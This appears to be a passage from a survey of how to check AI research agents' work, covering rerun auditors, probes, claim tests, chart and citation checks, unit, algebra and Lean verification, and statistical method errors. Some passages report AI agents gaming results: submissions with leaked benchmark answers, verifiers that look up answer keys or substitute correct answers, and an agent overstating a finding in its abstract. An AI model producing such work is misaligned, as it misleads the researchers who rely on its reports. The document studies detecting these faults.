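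Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and with Static-Audit, a version of Luo and colleagues' auditor adapted to this task. All three ran on GPT-5.4. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Auditor | Projects with a mismatch that it flagged (of 28) | Projects without one that it flagged (of 68) | Correct on whether the numbers reproduce (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
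| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | Does not run code |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 76 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 87 |

Static-Audit caught every mismatch, but only because it flagged 94 of the 96 projects. This isn't quite a fair test of Static-Audit, since its original version looked for different faults. ReAgent is much more useful, although 16 of its 39 flags were false alarms.

The four labels also keep a failed rerun from counting as proof that a claim is false. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24. ReAgent got 30.66, but it could run only the last part of the program because the file that should have held the model's weights was a web page. It labelled the result "blocked" rather than "mismatched". In another project, Codex ran a simplified version of the experiment to save compute and concluded that nobody could verify the claimed improvement. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got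 exactly the reported score.

Shen and colleagues note that a project can pass because its paper and code agree, even if both share flawed assumptions, an unsuitable experimental design or a wrong conclusion. All of the projects came from one system, so the rates may not apply to other agents.

Even a quick reading of the code can reveal faults. In the last week of the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, one laboratory founded a journal, with an agent as editor and other agents as referees who saw only the text. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. When the laboratory ran out of credit and the referees stopped, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Maier recounts that it found a fault in each within 15 minutes. One program's verifier looked up the answer key, another program gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the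 third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent had checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrawn the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. A rerun would have reproduced the 91.7%, and the number would have matched the output file, so neither check would have revealed the leak.

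### Probing the result

Reading can raise a suspicion, but confirming it usually takes another calculation. A probe is code that the verifier writes to test for a particular fault. For the lost clinic, one line is enough:

```python
readings["patient_id"].isin(patients["patient_id"]).mean()
```

This gives the share of readings whose patient number appears in the other file. It should be 1, but here it is 0.66. Other probes shuffle the labels to see whether an effect disappears, change the random seed, or recompute a result from the raw data with new code. Some trained step scorers, such as DataPRM, can write probes too.

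The agents' journal shows how much probes add to criticism based on the text alone. The text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation. The editor explained that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Since they objected to broken and corrected drafts at nearly the same rate, an objection was very weak evidence that a draft was broken.

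A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. The scripts overturned the paper's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). The referees' labels were therefore somewhat informative, but an editor who acted only on the major criticisms would have missed the 24 minor ones that overturned the conclusion.

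These figures come from Maier's account of the study, whose setting suited probes. Most of the experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, so running another script took little compute. In a field where one experiment takes a month or needs a telescope, a verifier can probe the analysis but can't easily repeat the measurement. According to Times Higher Education, Ahmad and colleagues also concluded that interaction among agents wasn't enough by itself to ensure rigour.

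A check is most useful when its writer doesn't share the assumptions of whoever wrote the original code. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that, in its first fully autonomous run, searched for a large set of code words in which no two were too similar. A separate step then wrote a new checker directly from the problem statement. The two checkers agreed, and a further test found that the longest sequence any two words had in common was 13 symbols, below the limit of 14. A second run ended with a reversed score that every check missed. Using several agents doesn't guarantee independence. Many of the 936 agents ran on the same families of models, and Maier notes that they shared blind spots.

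### Sentences that compare several numbers

A sentence about a table can be false even when every number in the table is correct. For example, a paper might say that method A beats method B on every dataset when the table shows that B wins on one. ARATest, a system by He and colleagues, turns such claims into tests that software can run.

The idea comes from property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that should hold for all inputs and software tries many of them. One such rule is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. For a research claim, a short declaration fixes three things: which cases count ($P$), which numbers to read for each case ($O$), and what comparison must hold between them ($Q$). In simplified form, the test is

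$$\text{for every case } x \text{ with } P(x):\quad Q(x, O(x)).$$

The claim is "violated" if any case fails and "holds" if all cases pass. It is "inconclusive" if no case fails but some are too close to decide, for example because rounding hides the difference. Claims about a minimum number of cases have their own rule. A language model writes the declaration and a second one reviews it, but fixed code computes the verdict.

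Deciding which cases a claim covers is the hard part. One paper claimed that, on four named datasets, a new measure predicts performance on unfamiliar images better than ordinary accuracy does. Its table also includes a fifth dataset where ordinary accuracy predicts better, but the claim explicitly excludes it. A test that used every row would wrongly reject the claim.

He et al. applied ARATest to 243 claims in 33 research records, mostly compiled from published papers. They obtained a faithful declaration, linked to evidence, for 54 claims. Of these, 32 held, eight were violated and 14 were inconclusive, so the system reached a verdict on 40 claims, about one in six of the total. The team designed the catalogue of tests with these claims in view, so the system may do worse on new papers. Theorems and explanations of mechanisms generally don't fit this kind of test.

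Four of the eight violations came from mistakes in compiling the records, not from the papers. Two of the rest were numerical errors that the papers' authors confirmed. In one, the text gave a method's training speedup over a rival as 8.4 times, but the training times in the paper's table were 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66.

The team also planted 553 faults in tables from two papers by changing cells so that a stated comparison became false. ARATest caught all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls. A language model judge caught 342 with the same information, and 319 when it also had a calculator. The result is impressive but narrow, because the planted faults were the kind that ARATest checks. Still, it shows that a language model is a poor choice for comparing numbers once someone has written down the comparison.

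ARATest can also have an agent rerun a paper's released code with new random seeds, reordered data or a changed setting. Of six such tests on two papers, four held. The other two revealed behaviour that couldn't be seen in the published numbers, but were inconclusive under the rules set in advance. Of 11 later checks run without human review, six held and none was violated.

He and colleagues treat passes and failures differently. A failure comes with the numbers that caused it, so anyone can repeat the calculation, and if the claim is about every case, further evidence can't undo the failure. A pass covers only the cases tested, and one new case can overturn it, so ARATest never marks a claim as established. Failures still need checking, because the declaration may specify the wrong metric or the agent may have run the wrong experiment. Passes on new runs need checking too, because if the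 agent was supposed to change the random seed and didn't, the test will pass without having tested anything.

### Charts and citations

To check a chart, a verifier can save the data behind it, recompute each plotted value and compare the results with the saved data. This catches a bar drawn from the wrong column or a figure left over from an earlier run. Charts can also reveal problems that a correct statistic hides. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets with almost the same averages and the same correlation, about 0.82. In one of them, ten of the eleven points lie on a vertical line and the remaining point produces the whole correlation.

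*Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes EDAgent, a system built around this use of charts. EDAgent runs the statistics first, then looks for what could make each finding misleading, such as one extreme point or a very small subgroup, and draws a chart to check for that problem. A language model compares the chart with the finding and decides whether to retain, qualify or reconsider the interpretation. The system keeps a record linking the original output, the feature seen in the chart and the final wording.

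On reports about 87 public datasets, EDAgent received the top mark for factual and visual consistency in 87.4% of cases, and for checking statistics against charts in 93.1%. These marks are weak evidence that the interpretations were right, because GPT-5.1 graded each report only once and was also the model EDAgent used to write the findings, code the charts and judge them. The study also didn't compare the full reports with another system's or use human judgements to check that they were correct. Fu and colleagues describe the scores as performance under their own grading scheme and call for statistical confirmation and expert review of important findings. EDAgent also can't run a new calculation when a chart raises a doubt.

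A verifier needs to check both that a cited work exists, with the stated authors, title and year, and that it supports the sentence citing it. Language models sometimes invent references, but rule-based software can settle most cases by searching a library database. Checking support requires finding the relevant passage and judging whether it says the same thing about the same population, quantity and conditions, which usually takes a language model or a human reader.

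Passing the first check is only weak evidence of passing the second. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Those systems are old now, and the rate for current agents may be quite different.

A statement can be false even when its citation is real and supports it. Qazinform reports that the chemist Sebastian Pios was using an AI model whose boiling point predictions repeatedly differed from the values in a standard reference database. Pios first assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the errors were in the database. A citation checker would have passed any paper that copied those values accurately.

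### A grounded number for the wrong question

Similarly, a number can be grounded in the code's output and still not answer the question. Suppose the report on the blood-pressure trial says, "We joined the two files and compared the readings with a t-test", and gives the p-value that the program printed. It comes from the right output of the right run, a rerun reproduces it, and the code does what the sentence says. But the p-value was computed from only the 66 patients at two of the clinics, and the question was about all 100.

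*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that a reviewer reran the first drafts of five agent-written studies and reproduced the reported numbers in all of them. In one case, the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the submitted one. The main objections were about what the numbers meant. For example, one study took the labels it was auditing from the same database it used as ground truth, so agreement between the two was weak evidence that the labels were right.

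The most serious objection was to the paper that had regenerated perfectly. It reported an improvement from adding embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items such as words or documents. As a control, the agent had also shuffled the embeddings, which should have removed any useful information, but the shuffled versions changed the result as much as the real ones. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in such a case, but it didn't apply the rule in the abstract. After the review, the agent rewrote its main finding to say that an improvement due to the embeddings "was not established".

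## Checking derivations with units, algebra and formal proof

Some steps in an agent's analysis are arguments with no code to run, such as deriving a formula, rearranging an equation or reasoning from a law to a prediction. A verifier can check the units of such a step, redo its algebra, or require a formal proof.

### Units

Dimensional analysis takes the least work of these checks. It compares the units on the two sides of an equation. Any two quantities that the agent adds or subtracts must also have matching units. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) describes a program that computes $F - ma$, a force minus a mass times an acceleration. Both terms are in newtons (kg·m/s²). If the programmer uses velocity instead of acceleration, the second term is in kg·m/s, and the compiler rejects the line before the program runs.

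Suppose an agent has to work out how fast a stone is moving after it falls 20 metres from rest. The stone's kinetic energy equals the energy it lost in falling, $mgh$. But the agent remembers kinetic energy as $mv^2$ when it should be $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$:

$$mgh = mv^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\sqrt{gh}=\sqrt{9.8\times 20}=14\ \text{m/s}.$$

The right answer is $\sqrt{2gh}$, or 19.8 m/s. The wrong formula, $\sqrt{gh}$, passes a unit check because m/s² times m is m²/s², and the square root of that is m/s. The check can't detect the missing 2 because 2 has no units. The same is true of a wrong sign or a missing π.

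*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines unit checks with recalculation. The model writes each step in a fixed format that names an operation, its inputs and its result. The verifier repeats the operation, checks that the two results agree to within one part in 100,000, and checks the units with the software library Pint. The stone's wrong formula could pass these checks too, because the agent evaluated $mv^2$ correctly. To train a scorer on errors the checks miss, Zi and colleagues replaced one formula with another from the same field, or swapped two quantities with the same units, such as initial and final velocity.

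On 100 longer mathematics problems, a small model using ordinary Python ran code with flawed logic and got no error message in 21% of cases. The full system reduced this to 5%. Zi and colleagues attribute the drop to the unit and structure checks, but the full system also included the trained scorer, and units seldom matter in mathematics problems.

A unit check also needs correct units as input. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system that searches for scaling laws, a language model assigns dimensions to each quantity. GPT-4o mini often got the exponents wrong, and GPT-4.1 mini made errors mainly on derived and electromagnetic quantities. Letting the models revise their work after a check against reference records raised GPT-4o mini's success rate by 52.5 percentage points and GPT-4.1 mini's by 15. GPT-5 mini gained only 2 points because it made few such mistakes, so newer models probably need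 this help less.

### Algebra and substitution

A computer algebra system, such as SymPy, manipulates formulas exactly. It can confirm that $v=\sqrt{gh}$ follows from $mgh=mv^2$ and catch any algebra mistake in between. It cannot detect that the agent started from the wrong equation, which should have $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$ on the right-hand side.

Even comparing two formulas can be hard. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, gave models 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical basis of particle physics. They used SymPy to compare each answer with a reference, and asked Claude Opus 5 to judge whenever SymPy couldn't confirm a match. GPT-6.1-Sol got all 75 right, but the published percentages imply that SymPy confirmed only 51 of them. Some correct answers use a different convention from the reference, so a failed match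 is weak evidence of an error. A match doesn't show that the derivation is sound either, because Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes reached a correct answer through reasoning that didn't support it, though stronger models did so less often.

Another common check is to substitute the proposed answer back into the problem. Suppose someone throws a ball upwards at 20 m/s. Taking gravity as 10 m/s², its height after $t$ seconds is $20t-5t^2$ metres. Asked when the ball is 15 metres up, an agent answers "after 1 second". Substitution gives $20-5=15$, so the answer passes. But the ball is at 15 metres again on its way down, after 3 seconds. Solving the whole equation shows this:

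$$20t-5t^2=15 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 5(t-1)(t-3)=0.$$

A verifier that compares the full set of solutions, 1 and 3, with the agent's answer will find the omission. Yin saw a similar omission in practice, when an agent's answer of 2 passed the substitution check although the solutions were 0 and 2. In a trial of 20 problems that tested answers at sampled points, three wrong answers passed, each because the sample didn't include the missing value or gap. Sampling more points makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

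Checks that take little compute can also reject correct steps. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) runs them while the model is still reasoning, and warns that a check without context may reject a claim that holds under the problem's assumptions. For example, a check might reject $\sqrt{x^2}=x$ because it is false for negative numbers, even though it is true when $x$ is a length.

The verifier may also receive the wrong equation. Yin's algebra verifier passed all 42 of its own tests. When an agent used it on 20 mathematics problems, the agent solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same model alone solved all 20 every time. The agent had often broken the problem down wrongly, and the verifier could only check the pieces it received. The trial couldn't have shown an improvement, since the model alone already had a perfect score, but it does show that adding a sound checker can make results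 worse.

Physicists also test a new formula against known results. A discussion in the Lean community (2026) quotes a physics paper with a formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured and another OpenAI model proved. The researchers checked it by hand with a standard recursion and then confirmed that it obeyed four known identities that weren't obvious from the formula. A wrong formula would probably fail at least one of these tests.

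### What Lean checks and what it takes as given

Lean 4, the current version of the proof assistant, can show that a conclusion follows in every case its assumptions allow. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, illustrate it with a proof that kinetic energy is never negative. The version below repeats the stone example's mistake and leaves out the half:

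```lean
noncomputable def kineticEnergy (m v : ℝ) : ℝ := m * v ^ 2

theorem energy_not_negative (m v : ℝ) (hm : 0 < m) :
    0 ≤ kineticEnergy m v := by
  unfold kineticEnergy
  positivity
```

The first line defines kinetic energy for real numbers `m` and `v`. The theorem states that if the mass is positive (`hm`), the energy is at least zero. The last two lines are the proof. `unfold` replaces the name with its definition, and `positivity` is a small program that searches for a proof of this kind of inequality and passes any proof it finds to the kernel.

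Because the kernel checks the finished proof, it doesn't matter whether a person, a program or a language model found it. Lean itself could have bugs, but de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that other software can check exported proofs independently.

Lean correctly accepts the theorem above, since $mv^2$ is never negative, but the definition is still wrong. Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. Lean checks only the first.

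People can test a definition by proving that it has the consequences it should. For example, they might test a definition of kinetic energy by trying to prove that the work done on an object equals the kinetic energy it gains. The proof would fail if the definition were $mv^2$ instead of $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$. Krippendorf and colleagues report that many physics projects require such proofs before accepting a definition. They also warn about theorems that sound like physical laws but only restate what a definition assumes.

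An auditor should confirm that the file has no unproved placeholders and no unexpected axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof). An agent's failure to find a proof doesn't show that the claim is false.

### A valid proof from a false premise

A proof can also be valid when one of its assumptions about the world is false:

```lean
theorem mercury_is_solid
    (Substance : Type) (Metal Solid : Substance → Prop)
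    (mercury : Substance)
    (h1 : ∀ s, Metal s → Solid s)  -- all metals are solid at 20 °C
    (h2 : Metal mercury) :         -- mercury is a metal
    Solid mercury :=               -- so mercury is solid at 20 °C
  h1 mercury h2
```

The last line is the proof, which applies `h1` to mercury. Lean accepts it because the conclusion follows from the premises. No prover can test whether the premises themselves are true. Here `h2` is true, but `h1` is false because mercury is liquid at 20 °C. Finding that error requires observing mercury at that temperature or already knowing that it is liquid.

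At least `h1` is visible in the theorem. The agent could instead have declared it with Lean's `axiom` command, which would have made it available to every later proof in the file. If another axiom contradicted it, Lean would accept a proof of anything, including 0 = 1. Krippendorf and colleagues therefore recommend stating physical assumptions as hypotheses of the theorem.

### Having a person approve the assumptions

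*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a system that divides checking between Lean and a human researcher. An agent receives a scientific question in ordinary language, proposes a mathematical model, and lists any assumptions it has added to the information supplied. It then writes a Lean proof of its answer and revises the proof until Lean accepts it. The system extracts the assumptions and conclusions and shows them to the researcher as Lean code. If the researcher rejects any of them, the agent tries again.

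One of the four test questions concerns a box of 50 black and white balls. Someone has drawn ten black balls in a row without putting any back. In boxes like this one, black balls make up 0.75 of the total on average, and that share varies from box to box with a standard deviation of 0.1. What is the probability that the next ball is black?

1. The agent adds two assumptions. The number of black balls in a box follows a beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts like this, and every remaining ball is equally likely to be drawn next.
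2. The distribution has two unknown parameters, $a$ and $b$. The supplied mean and standard deviation determine them:

$$\frac{a}{a+b}=0.75,\qquad \frac{0.75\times 0.25\,(a+b+50)}{50\,(a+b+1)}=0.1^2.$$

3. Solving these gives $a=21.3$ and $b=7.1$. They work roughly like earlier sightings of 21.3 black balls and 7.1 white ones.
4. The ten black balls add 10 to $a$, so the probability that the next ball is black is

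$$\frac{21.3+10}{21.3+7.1+10}=\frac{313}{384}\approx 0.815.$$

The human judges the assumptions in step 1 and whether the Lean version states the question correctly, and Lean checks the rest. If the agent had misread the 0.1 as the spread of the underlying proportion used to fill the boxes, when it describes the boxes themselves, the same steps would give 0.840. Lean would accept that proof too.

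Medvedev and colleagues had two agents, built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, work on each question independently. All eight attempts produced a proof that both Lean and the researcher accepted.

| Question | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Lines the human checked (Claude; GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the next ball be black? | 313/384 | 313/384 | 23 of 363; 24 of 289 |
| How many fish are in a simulated lake? | About 5,875 in its central scenario | About 3,388 | 97 of 428; 39 of 207 |
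| When should salt go into heating water so that it boils sooner? | At once | At once | 41 of 329; 27 of 273 |
| How long does coffee take to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C? | About 22 minutes | 30–32 minutes | 25 of 115; 16 of 273 |

The agents needed one to six rounds of human review per question. The researcher usually read about 30 lines and never more than 97, which meaningfully reduces the work of reviewing.

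The coffee answers differ because Claude assumed a cup that stores no heat, while GPT assumed one that does, which made its coffee cool more slowly. Medvedev and colleagues count both answers as correct because they had asked for a prediction from a thermal model and left the choice of cup to the agent. In the lake problem, Claude's estimate ranged from about 2,800 to about 17,000 fish, depending on how easily it assumed an observer could detect them. Lean had checked the reasoning, but most of the uncertainty came from that assumption.

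The trial covered four small problems with familiar models. It didn't measure how often a reviewer would approve a bad assumption, which anyone relying on this method would need to know. The reviewer also has to be able to read Lean.

### Where the guarantee comes from

Yin's *Grading the Graders* sorts verifiers into six "verification autonomy levels" according to where their standard comes from and what a pass guarantees.

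| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Rules taken from the problem, or a recomputation | The output matches the rule or the recomputation |
| L2 | An independent standard, such as a known answer | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A method that can fully decide one property | No answer is missing, for that property |
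| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing within that domain |
| L5 | A universal verifier | Impossible |

In the ball-throwing problem, substituting proposed values is an L2 check and solving the whole equation is an L3 check. Testing more values can't raise a check from L2 to L3, because the check still covers only the values proposed. An L2 check may make fewer mistakes in practice than an L3 check, since the levels don't measure accuracy.

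Parts of the same system can be at different levels. Yin's main example is Safe, a 2025 system that translates each step of a solution into Lean. Lean's kernel is at L4, but the translation is at L0, because a language model writes the formal statements and nothing independent confirms that they are the right ones. The same model also decides which cases the statements cover. Suppose the task is to show that a material is stable at every temperature, and the model proves one theorem for temperatures below 300 K and another for those above. Lean accepts both, although neither covers 300 K. Lean would expose the gap only if the model also had to prove a theorem about all temperatures.

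Gaps like this occur in human work too. Krippendorf and colleagues describe an example from a widely cited 2006 paper on an extension of the theory of the Higgs boson. One of them, Tooby-Smith, formalised the paper's condition for stability and found that it missed some edge cases.

Yin's levels need more testing. Language models that applied the levels agreed well with one another but only moderately with Yin, and Yin hasn't yet tested the levels with independent human raters.

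### Misreading, wrong laws and miscalculation

*Reason, Reward, Refine* (Jaiswal, Jain et al., 2026) divides errors in physics solutions into three types: misreading the problem, for example by finding the wrong quantity; applying the wrong law, or a law outside the conditions where it holds; and miscalculating after a correct setup. The tools in this section catch very different shares of the three types.

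| Check | Misreading the problem | Applying the wrong law | Miscalculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Only if the wrong quantity has different units | Only if the units then disagree | Only if the slip changes the units |
| Computer algebra | No | No | Yes, if it can handle the expressions |
| Substitution | No, if it uses the misread problem | No, if it uses the same law | Often, but it can't find missing answers |
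| Lean | No | Only if the agent has to prove the law from accepted assumptions | Yes, for every step in the proof |
| A person reading the assumptions | Yes, with care | Yes, with knowledge of the field | Not reliably |

Jaiswal and colleagues trained four small models with a different kind of help for each type of error: a prompt to reread the problem, the relevant formula from a reference collection, or a calculation in Python. Miscalculations became less common in three of the four models. Wrong-law errors still appeared in more than 42% of every model's wrong answers, and their share rose in two models, so giving a model the right law didn't ensure that it applied the law correctly.

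Stronger models make a different mix of mistakes. In *PRL-Bench* (2026), a test of research-level physics from April, choosing the wrong physical model or formula was still the main failure, even for leading systems. By October, Liu and colleagues found that the best models rarely made such errors. The remaining mistakes were miscalculations, textbook results used where they didn't apply, and answers to a different question from the one asked. Their problems stated the assumptions and had a single answer, which presumably made choosing the wrong law less likely.

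Misreading may therefore account for a growing share of errors. In *Physics-R1* (2026), one annotator sorted 100 wrong or partly wrong olympiad answers from a Claude Sonnet model. Thirty answered a neighbouring part of the question, ten addressed an unrelated problem, and 22 had wrong or missing physics. Formal checks are weakest against misreading because they start from a translated version of the problem. Even Zi and colleagues' verifier relies on a language model to extract the given values, and that model captured all of them in 95.2% of cases.

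One error of any type can invalidate a derivation whose other steps are sound. In *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.6% for its steps on olympiad problems but got only 28.1% of the final answers right.

### Why mathematics has the advantage

Computers can now check proofs at the frontier of mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time, and published a Lean version with the proof. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results, many of them with Lean proofs. Lean's main mathematical library held 289,120 theorems by late September.

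Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no mathematician can personally verify every result, and that Lean removes much of the repeated checking. Anthropic's proof runs to 13 million lines, which nobody could realistically review. But its readers mainly need to check the short statement it proves, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2.

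Translating physics into Lean has also become cheap. For *FormalScience* (2026), one expert working with language models formalised 200 physics statements and their proofs within a month, for about $50. But a theorem in physics is only part of the scientific claim. Someone still has to do the harder work of judging whether the definitions describe the real system, the approximations are good enough, and the premises are true.

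Medvedev and colleagues point out that Lean derives conclusions from assumptions, while scientists usually infer a theory from observations. No amount of data logically implies a theory, so formalizing that inference requires an extra assumption, such as a probability model. Yin concludes that claims about the open world can't rise above L2, although a formal rule can be complete for its own inputs. For example, Yin replaced a handwritten check on diagnoses with the Alvarado score, a clinical rule for suspected appendicitis. For one patient with missing test results, the possible scores ran from 3 to 8, so the rule could not support a definite diagnosis. It could establish what the score allowed, but not whether the patient had appendicitis.

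In the blood-pressure trial, likewise, a formal proof of the p-value would still assume that the 400 readings are independent, which depends on how the researchers collected them.

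## Checking whether the method suits the question

The 400 blood-pressure readings are not independent, because the researchers took four from each patient, so the agent chose the wrong test and its p-value is far too small. This is a methodological error, meaning a choice of data, test, adjustment, metric or comparison that doesn't suit the question, even if the agent carries it out correctly. Rerunning the code or tracing the number to its source won't reveal the error.

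### What is wrong with p = 0.017

The t-test counts every row as a separate piece of evidence. But a patient with high blood pressure on Monday will probably still have it on Thursday, so a second reading from the same patient adds much less information than a reading from someone new.

How much less depends on the within-patient correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if two readings from one patient are no more alike than readings from two different patients, and 1 if each patient's readings are all the same. Suppose it is 0.8. With $m$ readings per patient, the variance of the estimated drug effect is larger than the t-test assumes by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

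$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+3\times 0.8 = 3.4.$$

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimate, is the square root of the variance, so it should be $\sqrt{3.4}\approx 1.84$ times as large as the agent's test assumed. Suppose that half the patients took the drug, that blood pressure readings have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and that the drug group's average is 3.6 mmHg lower.

| | Treating the 400 readings as independent | Allowing for four readings per patient |
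|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | 3.6 mmHg | 3.6 mmHg |
| Standard error | 1.5 mmHg | 2.8 mmHg |
| t (difference divided by standard error) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| p | 0.017 | About 0.2 |

The 400 readings hold about as much information as 118 independent ones (400 divided by 3.4). With p at about 0.2, the trial gives little evidence that the drug works, but it doesn't show that the drug fails. An agent that treated such readings as independent would declare about 29% of useless drugs effective, when the test is supposed to limit such mistakes to 5%.

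The simplest correct analysis is to average each patient's four readings and run the t-test on the 100 averages. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between patients separately from the variation within them, would also work.

Pseudoreplication, the error of treating repeated measurements as independent observations, can occur in any dataset that contains them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against counting each of a language model's answers as if it came from a separate participant. The experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) produced many outputs from each prompt. In one measurement, counting every output separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

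### What a verifier needs in order to catch it

To catch the error in the blood-pressure trial, a verifier needs a column of patient numbers and a rule:

```python
repeated = data["patient_id"].duplicated().any()
arms = data.groupby("patient_id")["took_drug"].nunique().max()
if repeated and arms == 1:
    print("Average each patient's readings or model the dependence")
```

The first line checks for patients who appear more than once. The second confirms that no patient has readings both with and without the drug. If each patient had tried both, the ordinary t-test would usually err in the other direction and miss real effects, because it does not account for each patient serving as their own comparison.

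The rule also has to match the way the researchers assigned the drug. Suppose they had assigned it by clinic, so that everyone at a clinic got the same treatment. Patients at one clinic share its staff and equipment, so even the 100 averages would not be independent. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes an automated auditor that reviews proposed analyses before anyone runs them. It does not allow the main analysis to group data at a lower level than the assignment, such as by patient when the drug was assigned by clinic.

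The error is easy to hide by accident. An agent might drop the patient numbers because it doesn't need them, or the hospital might have exported the file without them. If each row has its own record number, a check for duplicates will pass. A careful verifier might still notice that ages repeat in fours or that neighbouring rows look alike. But if someone has shuffled the rows and kept only the drug and pressure columns, four readings from each of 100 people look the same as one reading from each of 400, and the verifier would need the study protocol to tell which it has.

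*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a study of simulated survey participants, had a similar problem despite an unusually good record of its runs. According to the paper, software can replay all 4,896 language-model runs byte for byte without calling a model again. Outside reviewers still found that the analysis had mishandled dependence in the data, though the archive made it possible to diagnose and correct the fault.

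Agents often make this general kind of mistake. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from statistics teaching materials. Each task gives the agent a dataset and a hypothesis but no method, and some contain traps such as outliers or clustered observations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, correctly decided whether to reject the null hypothesis in 92.9% of attempts at the easier tasks but only 58.3% at the harder ones, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

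When the researchers also required a p-value close to the reference, the score on the harder tasks fell to 30.5%. They converted the p-values to z-statistics and allowed a gap of 0.5. The blood-pressure agent would fail, since p-values of 0.017 and 0.2 correspond to z-statistics of 2.4 and 1.3. The 30.5% is probably a little too low, because another sound method can give a different p-value from the one in the answer key.

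Miao and colleagues also examined 213 failures by a small model they had trained for hypothesis testing. In 78, the model had set up the wrong statistical model or misread the study design, and in 65 it had mishandled flawed data. They found no case where it had used the right data and statistical model but reported the wrong p-value.

### When the data can't decide the method

A file could contain the patient numbers, but sometimes the correct method depends on a fact that no amount of the same data can reveal.

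Suppose three measurements, $X$, $M$ and $Y$, are each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between $X$ and $M$ is 0.8, between $M$ and $Y$ 0.9, and between $X$ and $Y$ 0.72. The question is how much $Y$ would change if someone changed $X$.

Suppose first that $X$ is the dose of a drug, $M$ is its concentration in the blood and $Y$ is the relief it brings. The dose acts through the concentration:

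$$M = 0.8X + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = 0.9M + \text{noise}.$$

Raising the dose by one unit raises the concentration by 0.8 and the relief by $0.9\times 0.8 = 0.72$, so the effect of $X$ is 0.72.

Now suppose that $M$ is a person's age, $X$ is how grey their hair is and $Y$ is how stiff their arteries are. Age causes both of the others:

$$X = 0.8M + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = 0.9M + \text{noise}.$$

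Grey hair and stiff arteries again have a correlation of $0.8\times 0.9=0.72$, but dyeing someone's hair doesn't change their arteries, so the effect of $X$ is zero.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the three correlations determine everything about the data, so the two cases produce exactly the same distribution. Any analysis therefore gives the same result in both. A regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone gives 0.72. If the analyst adjusts for $M$, which means comparing only cases with the same value of $M$, the coefficient of $X$ becomes

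$$\frac{0.72-0.8\times 0.9}{1-0.8^2}=0.$$

| | Result without adjusting for M | Result after adjusting for M | True effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| M lies on the path from X to Y | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| M causes both X and Y | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

For the drug, adjusting is the mistake, because it holds fixed the very thing through which the dose works. For grey hair, failing to adjust is the mistake. A verifier that sees only the numbers and the code receives the same input in both cases, so it must accept the same analysis in both and be wrong in one of them. Rerunning the code won't help, and neither will a million more rows collected in the same way. (With other kinds of noise, the data can sometimes hint at the direction of cause, but only under further assumptions.)

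People settle such questions with knowledge from outside the dataset, such as the fact that grey hair doesn't cause ageing. If researchers had assigned $X$ at random, then $M$ could not have caused $X$, and the 0.72 would be valid. If nobody knows the answer, someone has to run a new experiment that changes $X$ and measures $Y$.

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Once a person has supplied one, *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) notes, an ordinary graph algorithm can choose the variables to adjust for without a language model. A verifier can therefore check an adjustment exactly against a graph, but it can't get the graph from the data alone.

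### Four runs that passed every check

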